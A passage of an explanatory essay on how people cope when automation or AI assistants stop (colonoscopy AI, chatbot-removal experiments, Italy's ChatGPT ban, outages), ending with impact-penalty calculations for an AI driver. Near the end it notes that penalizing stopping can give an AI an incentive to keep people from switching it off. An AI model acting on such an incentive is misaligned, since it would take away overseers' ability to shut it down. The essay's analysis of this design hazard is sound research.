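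Both of these smaller differences could be chance. The pattern also fits Osmani's explanation, because a heavier workload would lower detection with or without AI. If the only change had been that doctors became worse at working alone, detection with AI would not have fallen below the autumn level unless the software failed to make up for what the doctors now missed. That is possible, but in the 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 points.

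### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani also doubted that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether their habits had changed instead. If they had only picked up a bad habit, they might drop it within days of being told about it, without having to relearn a skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the study's own title, prefer to speak of skill reallocation. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting them less and may put the effort into exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The letter argues that this is harmful only if hospitals let unaided ability decline too far. It recommends regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without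 it.

Reallocation of this kind should improve some other outcome. The detection rate for advanced adenomas did not rise, although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. They inferred that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. Drivers on the Swedish test track similarly waited for the car to brake. But an endoscopist working without AI knows that no mark will appear, so the explanation works only if she still searches less out of habit.

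Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in the same correspondence that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs trials to establish whether the effect is real. This is a fair description of the study. Its result is a good reason to look for a gap, but a designer should not use it to set that gap at six points in a model.

### Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian study with a different design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

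| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their detection rate was still above its starting level, but mainly because the endoscopists who found the most polyps did a larger share of the examinations in that phase. When the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists, they found that the group did about as well as it had before using AI. They had expected the improvement to last. The experienced endoscopists showed no significant change in any phase.

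Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Unaided performance might fall while people alternate between working with and without AI, and recover once they stop using it permanently.

Two other differences could matter as much. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it, and its removal may have made little difference. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. The Polish endoscopists found no fewer advanced adenomas, so their decline may have been mainly in tiny growths. In that case, the same decline in Norway would hardly have shown up.

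The study has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. For this group, that phase also came more than a year after the first, and a doctor in training might improve enough in that time to hide a loss.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues makes the timing explanation less convincing. Its endoscopists also alternated between examinations with and without AI, for three years, and kept up their detection rate without it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that these endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of examinations without AI and only 0.7 per cent of those with it. Henry and East suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones.

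In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers answer that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so an endoscopist would hardly need AI to see them. They add that the patients probably differed in ways nobody measured. The reply is plausible, but this second point weakens their own finding, because if unmeasured differences between patients can more than double the cancer rate, they can also hide a fall of a few points in adenoma detection.

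There is even less evidence on training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Those who had trained with AI went on to have better quality measures than those who had trained without it, so the gap might be negative for new doctors.

### Fractions and reading without the chatbot

Randomized experiments avoid most of these difficulties because the people who never get the AI are a true never-deployed group. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three such experiments online with 1,222 people in the United States (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026).

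In the first, people solved 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group could use a chatbot for the first 12 problems. It ran on GPT-5 and already had the solutions, so people could get an answer by typing "answer?". The instructions had said that the chatbot would be missing for some problems, but it disappeared without further warning for the last three. The control group did all 15 problems alone. In both groups, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct one, and anyone could skip a problem.

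The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The results for the last three problems were:

| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

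All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is not reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who could not do fractions. But people with the chatbot could solve three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so the control group lost many of its weakest members while the AI group lost few.

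A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone excluded would have solved none of the last three problems. Putting them back gives

controls: 0.74 × 120 / 163 ≈ 54%

AI group: 0.57 × 185 / 191 ≈ 55%

and the gap is gone. The assumption is extreme, but it means that the first experiment cannot establish by itself that there is any harm.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7 per cent with AI and 12.9 per cent without. They also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and removed it at the same point as the chatbot, in case a sudden change on the screen was enough to hurt people's performance. The gap shrank to 6 points, or 7 among people who had solved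 all three easy problems.

### Who did worse

In the second experiment, the people with AI also reported how they had used it. The 61 per cent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, while the control group solved 77 per cent. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, so using the AI seems to have barely reduced their performance.

But people chose how to use the chatbot, and their choice probably reflects ability or motivation. The 12 per cent who reported not using it solved 89 per cent of the problems, far more than the controls. The chatbot can hardly have helped them, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less motivated, even though the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems.

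The random assignment gives a better estimate of the harm. The average loss across everyone offered AI was 6 points. If it fell entirely on the 61 per cent who asked for answers, each of them lost

6 / 0.61 ≈ 10 points

on average, a little less than the 12 points that separate them from the controls.

### Lost skill and lost motivation

People may skip a problem because they can't solve it or because they don't want to try. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence. They suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

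The table makes it possible to estimate roughly how much of the gap comes from skipping. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the AI attempted 92 per cent of the problems and solved 76 per cent, so they solved about 83 per cent of those they attempted. The controls solved about 90 per cent of theirs. If the first group had attempted 99 per cent, as the controls did, with the same rate of success, they would have solved

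0.99 × 83% ≈ 82%

and the gap would have been 7 points instead of 13. The same calculation reduces the gap from 17 to 11 points in the first experiment and from 6 to 4 in the second. Skipping therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap each time. The true share may be smaller, because people probably skip the problems they find hardest. It may also be larger, since somebody who has stopped trying can type a careless guess, which counts as an attempt.

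Even the part that looks like lost skill may be skill that people never gained. By the time of the test, the controls had practised on a dozen fractions, while many people with the chatbot had practised on almost none. Those people would do worse than the controls even if they were as good as when they arrived. This makes no difference to a penalty that compares two worlds at the same moment, because the gap is the same either way. It does affect the forecast of recovery, because people who have only missed some practice can catch up by practising.

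Participants in these experiments lost nothing by giving up. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers, and the fraction problems served no purpose outside the study. An endoscopist has to finish examining the bowel, and a nurse whose dosing software fails still has a patient to treat, so it would be a mistake to use these skip rates to forecast what either would do. The rates might be about right for someone whose chatbot disappears halfway through an optional online course.

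### An experiment that found no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, reached a different result with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, and a short report with a table and a figure. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, without AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions.

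The assistant raised scores on the main task by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. On the questions afterwards, people with less education who had lost the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than the controls, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. Those with more education scored 0.07 higher, which could be chance. In this study, then, measured scores in the stop-now world were the same as in the never-deployed world or slightly higher.

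Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13 per cent of the control group used AI though they were not supposed to, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. That could hide a small harm or benefit, but it is unlikely to turn a large loss into a gain.

### Why the experiments disagree

People in Argentina delegated about as much as people in the fractions experiment. Among those in Argentina who used the assistant, 64 per cent pasted its text into their reply in full, and in the fractions experiment 61 per cent mainly asked for answers.

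The questions asked after removal differed much more. In Argentina, they concerned the problem the assistant had just helped solve, so someone who had read its reply could repeat the diagnosis without being any better at diagnosing businesses. Cruces and colleagues are careful about this and describe gains that carry over rather than learning. Liu and colleagues mostly gave people new problems, so remembering an earlier answer was little help.

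Their own data support this reading. Among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent a long time on the task scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions than those who rushed, although both groups had handed in equally good replies. Apparently, people had to take in the answer for it to help them later. However, they chose how long to spend, so some of the difference may be due to other differences between people who take their time and people who rush.

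The controls also had more practice in the fractions study, where they solved a dozen problems, than in the Argentine study, where they solved a single business case. If missed practice caused much of the harm in the fractions experiments, participants in Argentina had much less practice to miss. A 2025 study of high school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues fits this explanation. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the study found that students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and that a version designed to guide them through the work partly reduced the harm.

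Pay is the remaining possible explanation. Participants in Argentina could earn up to 25,000 pesos, more than 15 hours' work at the minimum wage, and the amount depended partly on the questions they answered without AI. This gave them a reason to read what the assistant wrote and to keep trying once it was gone. Pay could therefore have removed the part of the gap that comes from giving up, but not obviously the other three-fifths, which suggests that the kind of question matters more than the money. If the Polish endoscopists' decline was real, it would be further evidence that stakes alone don't protect people, since the endoscopists had every reason to try.

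A direct test would give the Argentine participants a second, unfamiliar business to diagnose, or pay the American participants for each fraction problem they solve correctly. Until someone runs one, forecasts should distinguish between losing an AI partway through a task and starting a new task without it. In the first case, people can use what the AI has already told them, and may do as well as if they had never had it or slightly better. In the second, they are more likely to do worse.

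### How long the gap lasts

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, after a session of about 15 minutes. Their experiments cannot show whether the gap lasts until the next day, or how large it would be after a year of daily use. The colonoscopy studies cover longer periods, but their results conflict on whether there is a gap.

The length of an inaction rollout therefore matters here as well. Suppose that endoscopists' detection rate is 6 points lower on the day the AI stops, and that the loss halves with every month they work without it. (The halving time is invented.) Averaged over T months, the gap is

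6 · (1 − 2^(−T)) / (T · ln 2)

which gives 4.3 points for a rollout of one month and 0.7 points for a rollout of a year. A designer who took the six points from Poland and applied them to a whole year would overestimate the loss about eightfold. One who took the Norwegian result would see no loss on the first day, when there might be a large one.

In all of the experiments, the researchers also asked participants not to use another AI once the first was gone, and gave them the next problem straight away. During a real outage, people can open a rival chatbot or put the work off until the service returns, in which case their unaided skill may hardly matter.

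## Chatbot outages and Italy's ChatGPT ban

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in the country. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after addressing the authority's objections. ChatGPT had been public for about four months, but some Italian programmers complained online that it had already become an essential part of their daily routine.

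People who tried to use ChatGPT saw a message about the block, so the stop was announced rather than silent. The ban applied only in Italy, so researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries who still had access. Three studies did this using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

### Three estimates of the ban's effect

The first estimate appeared while the ban was still in force. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

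That figure covers only developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and only their chance of publishing a release on a given day. A release is a packaged version of a program that other people can download and install. Their daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4 per cent. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. Their total activity did not measurably change, nor did any activity by users without an affiliation.

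The 50 per cent fall in releases is the only statistically significant result among the main table's 16 estimates of the ban's effect. At the 5 per cent threshold, 16 estimates would produce nearly one such result on average by chance, even if the ban had no effect. Chance is a somewhat less likely explanation because releases were Kreitmeir and Raschky's preferred measure, but the 50 per cent figure is still a poor guide to how much work people stopped doing.

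A year later, they replaced the paper with a larger study of over 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It found no clear change in overall output over the first four working days of the ban. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 8 per cent more likely to do productive work on a given day, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Project owners also accepted more of the code changes these users proposed. But Italian users were about a third less likely to close an issue (a bug report or request on a project's to-do list).

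Losing a tool could help people if the tool often misleads them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers to 52 per cent of 517 programming questions, and people overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. Inexperienced programmers may lose more time to such errors than ChatGPT saves them. Kreitmeir and Raschky also mention that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

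The third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found nearly the opposite. It followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italians produced 6.4 per cent less than the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 2 to 10). Novices produced 15.2 per cent less (roughly 8 to 22), while more experienced users showed no significant change.

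| Study | Comparison countries | Measure | Days or weeks of the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Chance of a release on a given day | 2 working days | About −50% for users with an affiliation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Chance of any productive activity on a given day | 4 working days | No clear change overall; about +8% for less experienced users |
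| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Number of new projects, code updates and proposed changes per week | 4 weeks | −6.4% overall; −15.2% for novices |

### Why the estimates differ

Releases are easy to postpone. A programmer who has finished a new version can publish it on Thursday instead of Monday, so releases could halve for two days while people wrote as much code as ever. If so, the missing releases should have turned up soon afterwards. Two days at 1.2 points below normal, made up over the next three working days in the study, would put those days

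2 × 1.2 / 3 = 0.8 points

above normal. The actual estimate for those days was 0.3 points below normal, and its confidence interval reaches only to about 0.5 above. Any catching up was therefore slower than that, or incomplete.

The 2024 measure has a different weakness. It counts a day with one code update the same as a day with ten, so it could miss programmers who still worked every day but got less done. Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they count activity instead, so this weakness is probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

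Bonabi and colleagues think that a few days are too short, because people design, write and test software in cycles that take longer. But in their own weekly results, the largest fall came in the first week:

- week 1: −7.9 per cent
- week 2: −2.9 per cent
- week 3: −0.7 per cent
- week 4: −7.4 per cent

Only the first of these is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the harm had needed weeks to build up, the first week should have looked better than the third. For users as a whole, the two studies may not disagree, because a drop of 1 to 4 per cent would fit both. The 2024 result is compatible with anything from a 4 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise, and the first-week result in *Beyond Code* is compatible with a fall of between 1 and 14 per cent.

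The results for inexperienced users are much harder to reconcile. The studies define the group differently. The 2024 paper uses the half of users with the newest accounts, some of whom had been on GitHub for six years, while Bonabi and colleagues use the newest quarter. ChatGPT might have helped real beginners while slowing down people with a few years' practice, but neither study tested this. Account age is also a crude measure of experience, since a veteran programmer may have a new account.

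### Getting around the ban

Italians could also get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or the Tor network, which hides the user's location. In both of their papers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs and use of Tor jumped soon after the ban. In the 2023 paper, they suggested that the time people spent getting around the ban explained the drop in releases.

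Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out VPNs by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people would have set one up. The results were similar to those for the full ban. That assumption is doubtful, because the search data suggest people began looking for a way around the ban within days.

They also tested whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, an AI code-completion tool that remained available in Italy. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in projects written in other languages. Switching would produce a smaller fall in the supported languages, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so they found no evidence of widespread switching.

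Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were accessible during the ban, but Bonabi and colleagues say Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. If those dates are right, few Italians could have switched to either during the ban.

People who used a VPN went back to the very system that was supposed to be unavailable. An AI that has really stopped leaves them no such option, so the ban probably understates what a real stop would do to users. The averages also include programmers who had never used ChatGPT. Suppose that half of the developers used it, and that 30 per cent of those got around the ban. (These numbers are invented.) Then only 35 per cent of developers lost anything, and an average fall of 6.4 per cent means that each of them produced

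6.4 / 0.35 ≈ 18 per cent

less. A designer who wants to know what happens to an AI's users when it stops needs a figure like this one, not the average for the whole country.

The Italians also did not make up the lost work after ChatGPT came back. Their output over the next four weeks was within 1 per cent of its usual level, whereas catching up on postponed work would have pushed it higher. Novices' output was still about 8 per cent below normal, although this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

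### Eight hours without an AI coding service

Most interruptions to AI services last hours, not weeks. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and internet companies since January 2025 and looked at what happened during them among programmers who write software that trades automatically on Ethereum, a public digital ledger. Their programs might buy a token on one exchange and sell it on another where the price is higher. Operators usually publish a new trading program on the ledger to start using it, so the ledger shows both when they release new code and whether their existing programs, or bots, are still trading.

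For each of 650 days, Wu counted how many of 8,997 operator addresses released a new trading program. He then used a Poisson regression to estimate how this number changed with each hour of disruption to OpenAI's or Anthropic's services on the same day and the three days before. The regression adjusts for the day of the week and the calendar month, so he could test, for example, whether fewer addresses released programs on a Tuesday with a long outage than would be expected for a Tuesday in that month.

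For an eight-hour disruption, the estimates are:

| Day | Addresses releasing new trading code, relative to the usual rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Over the four days together, there were about 15 per cent fewer releases than usual, with an interval from 0.1 to 31 per cent.

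Wu explains the pattern by the stages of writing software. An outage during final testing delays a release planned for that day, while an outage during the writing delays one planned for a day or two later. The delayed programs then come out on the last day. This is plausible, although it would have explained a sharp drop one day after the outage just as well. The final rise could also be chance. If the estimates are right, operators lost

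0.33 + 0.18 + 0.34 = 0.85

of a normal day's releases over the first three days and got 0.23 back on the fourth, so only about a quarter of the missing work had appeared by then.

Eight hours is also a long outage. The developer outages in the registry averaged about 3.6 hours at these two companies, counting only those that lasted between one hour and a day. In Wu's model, the effect on the day of such an outage would be

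0.67^(3.6/8) ≈ 0.84

or a fall of 16 per cent instead of 33.

Some of the checks support the view that the outages caused the fall. The same operators also publish many programs that have nothing to do with trading, and the number of addresses publishing programs of any kind hardly changed (0.94, interval 0.84 to 1.05). Allowing for simultaneous failures at cloud computing companies made no difference. The results from Base, a second blockchain, are less consistent. The number of operators releasing trading programs there fell to 0.88 of its usual level two days after an outage, but Wu found no change in the hourly number of new trading programs in an analysis that combined the outages of all AI companies.

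The paper is a preprint by a single author, and several of its intervals barely exclude zero change. Operators released only about four of these trading programs a day across all of Ethereum, so a few people's habits can change the result. The ledger also doesn't record which AI service people use or whether they switch when one fails, so the estimates mix people who lost their only tool with people who had another one open.

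### Bots that keep trading

People released less new code during outages, but existing bots kept making arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between exchanges, at 0.99 times their usual rate (interval 0.96 to 1.02). The bots don't use a language model while trading because they must act within milliseconds and a model takes seconds to answer.

The one exception was liquidations, in which a bot repays a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral. They fell to about a quarter of the usual rate in one of Wu's samples and to about half in a larger one. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move. If the bots depended on AI, the decline should also have started and ended with the outages, but it did not. Wu does not settle on a cause.

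These bots matter for the choice of baseline because they are partly the result of earlier help from AI. The stop-now baseline keeps everything the AI has helped to build, but under the idle-from-start baseline some of the bots would not exist, because the AI never helped anyone. An AI calculating the penalty for writing one more program would therefore find thousands of similar programs already running under the stop-now baseline and fewer under the idle-from-start baseline, even though programmers have the same idle AI in both.

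### Support agents who kept their pace

People can also retain some benefit from the AI's earlier help. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software company. A GPT-based assistant read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents resolved 15 per cent more chats per hour with the assistant.

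The assistant sometimes failed unexpectedly, and during those outages agents were still more productive than they had been before they had it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond take this as a sign of durable learning. According to Wu's summary of their results, the agents who kept their faster pace had used the assistant for several months. The 15 per cent figure is the average gain in ordinary use, so it would be wrong to use it in a rollout as the agents' advantage during an outage.

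The gap between the never-deployed and stop-now baselines therefore seems negative for these agents. A support agent sees the same problems repeatedly and can reuse a good reply from last week, much as participants in the Argentine experiment could reuse the assistant's diagnosis.

Wu sees his trading results as matching this finding, but the two have different causes. The support agents' results came from what they had learned. The bots kept trading because their code was already finished, and they would have done so even if their owners had learned nothing and could not repair them.

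The two groups also differed in whether they could wait. A support agent without her AI assistant still has to reply immediately to a customer in a live chat, while a programmer can leave a new trading program until tomorrow. Waiting a few hours can be more sensible than doing the work the slow way, so Wu's data would still show a fall in releases even if programmers retained as much from their AI as the support agents did.

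### Four days without a chatbot

Records of output don't show what people do instead of using the AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior programmer and a private English teacher. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, 200 entries in all, and gave an interview afterwards.

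Some put work off until the study was over, or dropped it. One student admitted that she had been postponing things and would now have to start on them. Some also lowered their standards. The same student usually had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor, but decided that it didn't have to be perfect that week. The English teacher took longer to find materials, and changed her schedule or worked overtime.

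Participants also asked other people for help, reluctantly at first, because they were used to asking a chatbot and worried about being a burden. Two found human help more useful. Participants also said that without an AI they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it, so a fall in output would be only part of what changed for them.

Switching to another model would probably have been the easiest response. One participant normally switched from ChatGPT to Grok when she wanted a second opinion, which she preferred to asking a person. Because Oh and colleagues barred participants from using any language model, the study could not measure how often people would switch in a real outage.

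The study had only ten participants, all volunteers, so it cannot show how common each response is. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study therefore probably missed the people a stop harms most, those who can neither postpone their work nor do it alone.

### Tasks that can wait

The simplest way to include users in an inaction rollout is to freeze them, so that nothing they did with the AI gets done until it returns. The simplest alternative is an instant takeover, in which they do all of it themselves from the next moment on. Both are poor descriptions of office work. A better model would let the response vary from task to task:

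E[loss] = p·L(postpone) + s·L(switch) + a·L(work alone)

Here p, s and a are the shares of tasks that people postpone, give to another AI or do themselves, and L is what they lose on each task as a result. People lose less from working alone if they retain what they have learned. L has to include lost quality as well as lost time, because people may accept lower standards.

Suppose that a task is worth 100 points, and that postponing it costs 5, switching to another model costs 2 and working alone costs 20. If a programmer postpones half of her tasks, switches for 30 per cent and does 20 per cent alone, the expected loss is

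0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.1 points per task

With these invented numbers, a user who froze would lose all 100 points if the work never got done, and a user who took over everything would lose 20. A support agent who can't postpone anything would also have to do the first group of tasks alone, which brings the share done alone to 70 per cent. The loss is then 14.6 points, or 7.6 if months with the assistant have halved the loss from working alone. All of these figures assume that another model is available, and none would be if every provider stopped at once, as the robotaxis did in San Francisco.

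The harm from postponing work is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on when the AI comes back. The people in an inaction rollout don't know that the AI will stay passive until the simulation ends. If the model copies their behaviour from ordinary outages, they will keep putting work aside for a service that never returns, and a delay that looked minor will become a growing backlog. Real users would eventually stop waiting and find another tool, as many Italians apparently did within days of a ban with no announced end. The participants in the South Korean study didn't have to decide when to stop waiting, because they knew from the start that they could use their chatbots again after four days.

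## Comparing the cases and computing the penalty

The eight bodies of evidence give very different pictures of how people respond when an automated system stops:

| Case | Announced or silent | Time budget | Chance of noticing | Delay | Quality of performance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching gauges | Silent | 10 s per fault | From low to over 80%, depending on the automation's record and on other work | Under 10 s for those who noticed | Hardly tested, since one key press was enough | Partial within 20 min of a full stop |
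| Takeover requests in simulators | Announced | Often 5–7 s | High | 2.7 s on average | Rougher than people already driving by hand | 35–40 s until steering was stable in one study |
| Cars that ignore an obstacle | Silent | About 3 s on the test track | Most drivers were watching the road, but 28% crashed | Some waited for the car to brake | Late or no braking in most Autopilot crashes | Not measured |
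| Air France 447 | Announced, but without the cause | About 2 min | Certain | Almost none | The pilot stalled the aircraft; 14 other crews kept control | None |
| Asiana 214 | Silent, apart from a label | 66 s, with a visible sign for the last 24 | Nobody noticed the label | 28 s after the speed fell below target | Right response, too late | None |
| San Francisco robotaxis | The cars asked remote workers for help; people nearby got no warning | Minutes, for an ambulance | Certain for anyone behind the car | At least 2 min in 1,593 stops | Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself | Hours |
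| Doctors and problem solvers without their AI | Usually obvious | The length of the task | Near certain | Almost none | From clearly worse to slightly better than without ever having AI | Unclear |
| Chatbot outages and Italy's ban | Obvious to anyone who tries the service | Often hours or days | Certain at the next use | Many tasks wait | From no clear change to 6.4% less output | No catching up in the four weeks after the ban |

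In every case, the response fell somewhere between everyone freezing and everyone immediately taking over as if they had been doing the job all along. Much of the response depended on conditions before the stop, such as how reliable the system had been, how people had trained and how many remote workers the company employed.

The cases differ in what went wrong. The Asiana crew did not notice that the automation had stopped, some drivers on the test track saw the obstacle and waited, and the Air France pilot took over at once but badly. In San Francisco, everyone nearby noticed, but help came late. A delay that kills a driver may make no difference to a programmer. Deaths, missed polyps and late software releases also have no common unit, so the calculation below covers only the driver on the motorway.

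### Four crash probabilities

Suppose that the lorry is 5 seconds ahead at 9:20. The loss L is the probability of a crash:

- 0.001 if the AI keeps driving
- 0.002 if the driver has been driving by hand all along
- 0.066 if the AI stops abruptly and she takes over as fast as the drivers in the simulator example
- 1 if the AI stops and she never reacts

All four inputs are illustrative, and the first two are invented. The third, 0.066, is the share of drivers who need more than 5 seconds in the lognormal example, so it depends on an assumed spread of takeover times. Using it here also assumes that every late driver crashes and no other driver does. "Measured model" below refers to this figure, because the average takeover time behind it comes from experiments.

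With the usual inaction rollout, continuing to drive would incur almost no penalty, because the AI would go passive in both futures and the crash probability would be about 0.066 in each. Lindner and colleagues object to such rollouts because an agent considering a jump can't plan its landing. They suggest that the agent instead simulate its current policy after the action, which here means that it keeps driving. The calculation does this, but the baseline still contains an abrupt stop.

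### When every difference counts

With the absolute difference as the deviation measure, the penalty before weighting is

d = | L(action) − L(baseline) |

Against the stop-now baseline, continuing to drive costs

frozen human: | 0.001 − 1 | = 0.999

instant takeover: | 0.001 − 0.002 | = 0.001

measured model: | 0.001 − 0.066 | = 0.065

The AI drives equally well in all three lines. Stopping costs zero in all of them, because the penalty compares the stop with itself.

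Suppose driving on earns a reward of 1, letting go of the wheel earns nothing, and the penalty weight λ is 20. The net reward for driving on is 0.98 under instant takeover, −0.30 under the measured model and −18.98 under the frozen-human model. Letting go has a net reward of 0, so the AI lets go under the last two models. Under the measured model, it does so even though it predicts that this makes a crash 66 times as likely. A task reward that counted crashes could prevent this, but impact penalties are meant to cover what designers forgot to include in the task reward.

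A smaller λ would also keep the AI driving, with an upper limit of about 15 under the measured model. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 1 second instead of 1.4, the crash probability after a stop is 0.029 and the limit rises to about 36. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the probability is 0.103 and the limit falls to about 10. For a silent stop, the test-track figures suggested that about 22 per cent of drivers would fail to act in time, which puts the limit below 5. To choose a λ that keeps the AI driving, a designer would need to know the spread of takeover times and whether the imagined stop sets off an alarm.

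The never-deployed baseline has a crash probability of 0.002, since the driver has been driving all along. Continuing then costs 0.001, and an abrupt stop costs

| 0.066 − 0.002 | = 0.064

under the measured model. With λ = 20, driving on scores 0.98 and stopping scores −1.28, so the AI keeps driving.

The idle-from-start baseline comes close to this if the driver was still alert at 9:00. In the BMW experiment, people driving by hand reacted in roughly half the time of those taking over from automation. If we halve the takeover times in the lognormal example, only 0.2 per cent of drivers take longer than 5 seconds. Adding the ordinary risk of driving by hand until 9:20 gives a crash probability of about 0.004, so the penalty for an abrupt stop at 9:20 is 0.062.

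However, penalizing an AI by 1.28 when it stops gives it an incentive to keep people from switching it off. The stop-now baseline adds no such incentive, which is a strong argument for giving inaction a penalty of zero.

### When only harm counts

A one-sided measure penalises an action only if it makes things worse than the baseline:

d = max( L(action) − L(baseline), 0 )

Continuing to drive is now free under every model, because the AI is safer than all of the baselines. But suppose that the AI could save time by squeezing past the lorry, with a crash probability of 0.05. That is 50 times as dangerous as its normal driving. The results for both measures are:

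| Baseline | Crash probability in the baseline | Continuing (absolute) | Abrupt stop (absolute) | Risky manoeuvre (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-now, frozen human | 1 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-now, instant takeover | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Stop-now, measured model | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| Never-deployed | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.048 |

Under the measured model, the manoeuvre incurs no penalty because an abrupt stop would be even more dangerous. If squeezing past the lorry earns an extra 0.5 in reward and λ is still 20, the manoeuvre scores 1.5, compared with 1 for ordinary driving. Under instant takeover, it scores 0.54, so the AI stays behind the lorry.

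*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a stricter definition of harm. An individual suffers harm whenever she does worse under the chosen action than she would have done under the alternative, even if the chosen action is better on average. In the example, the harm rate is the probability that the manoeuvre causes a crash that the driver would have avoided after an abrupt stop. If the two outcomes are independent, that is

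0.05 × (1 − 0.066) ≈ 0.047

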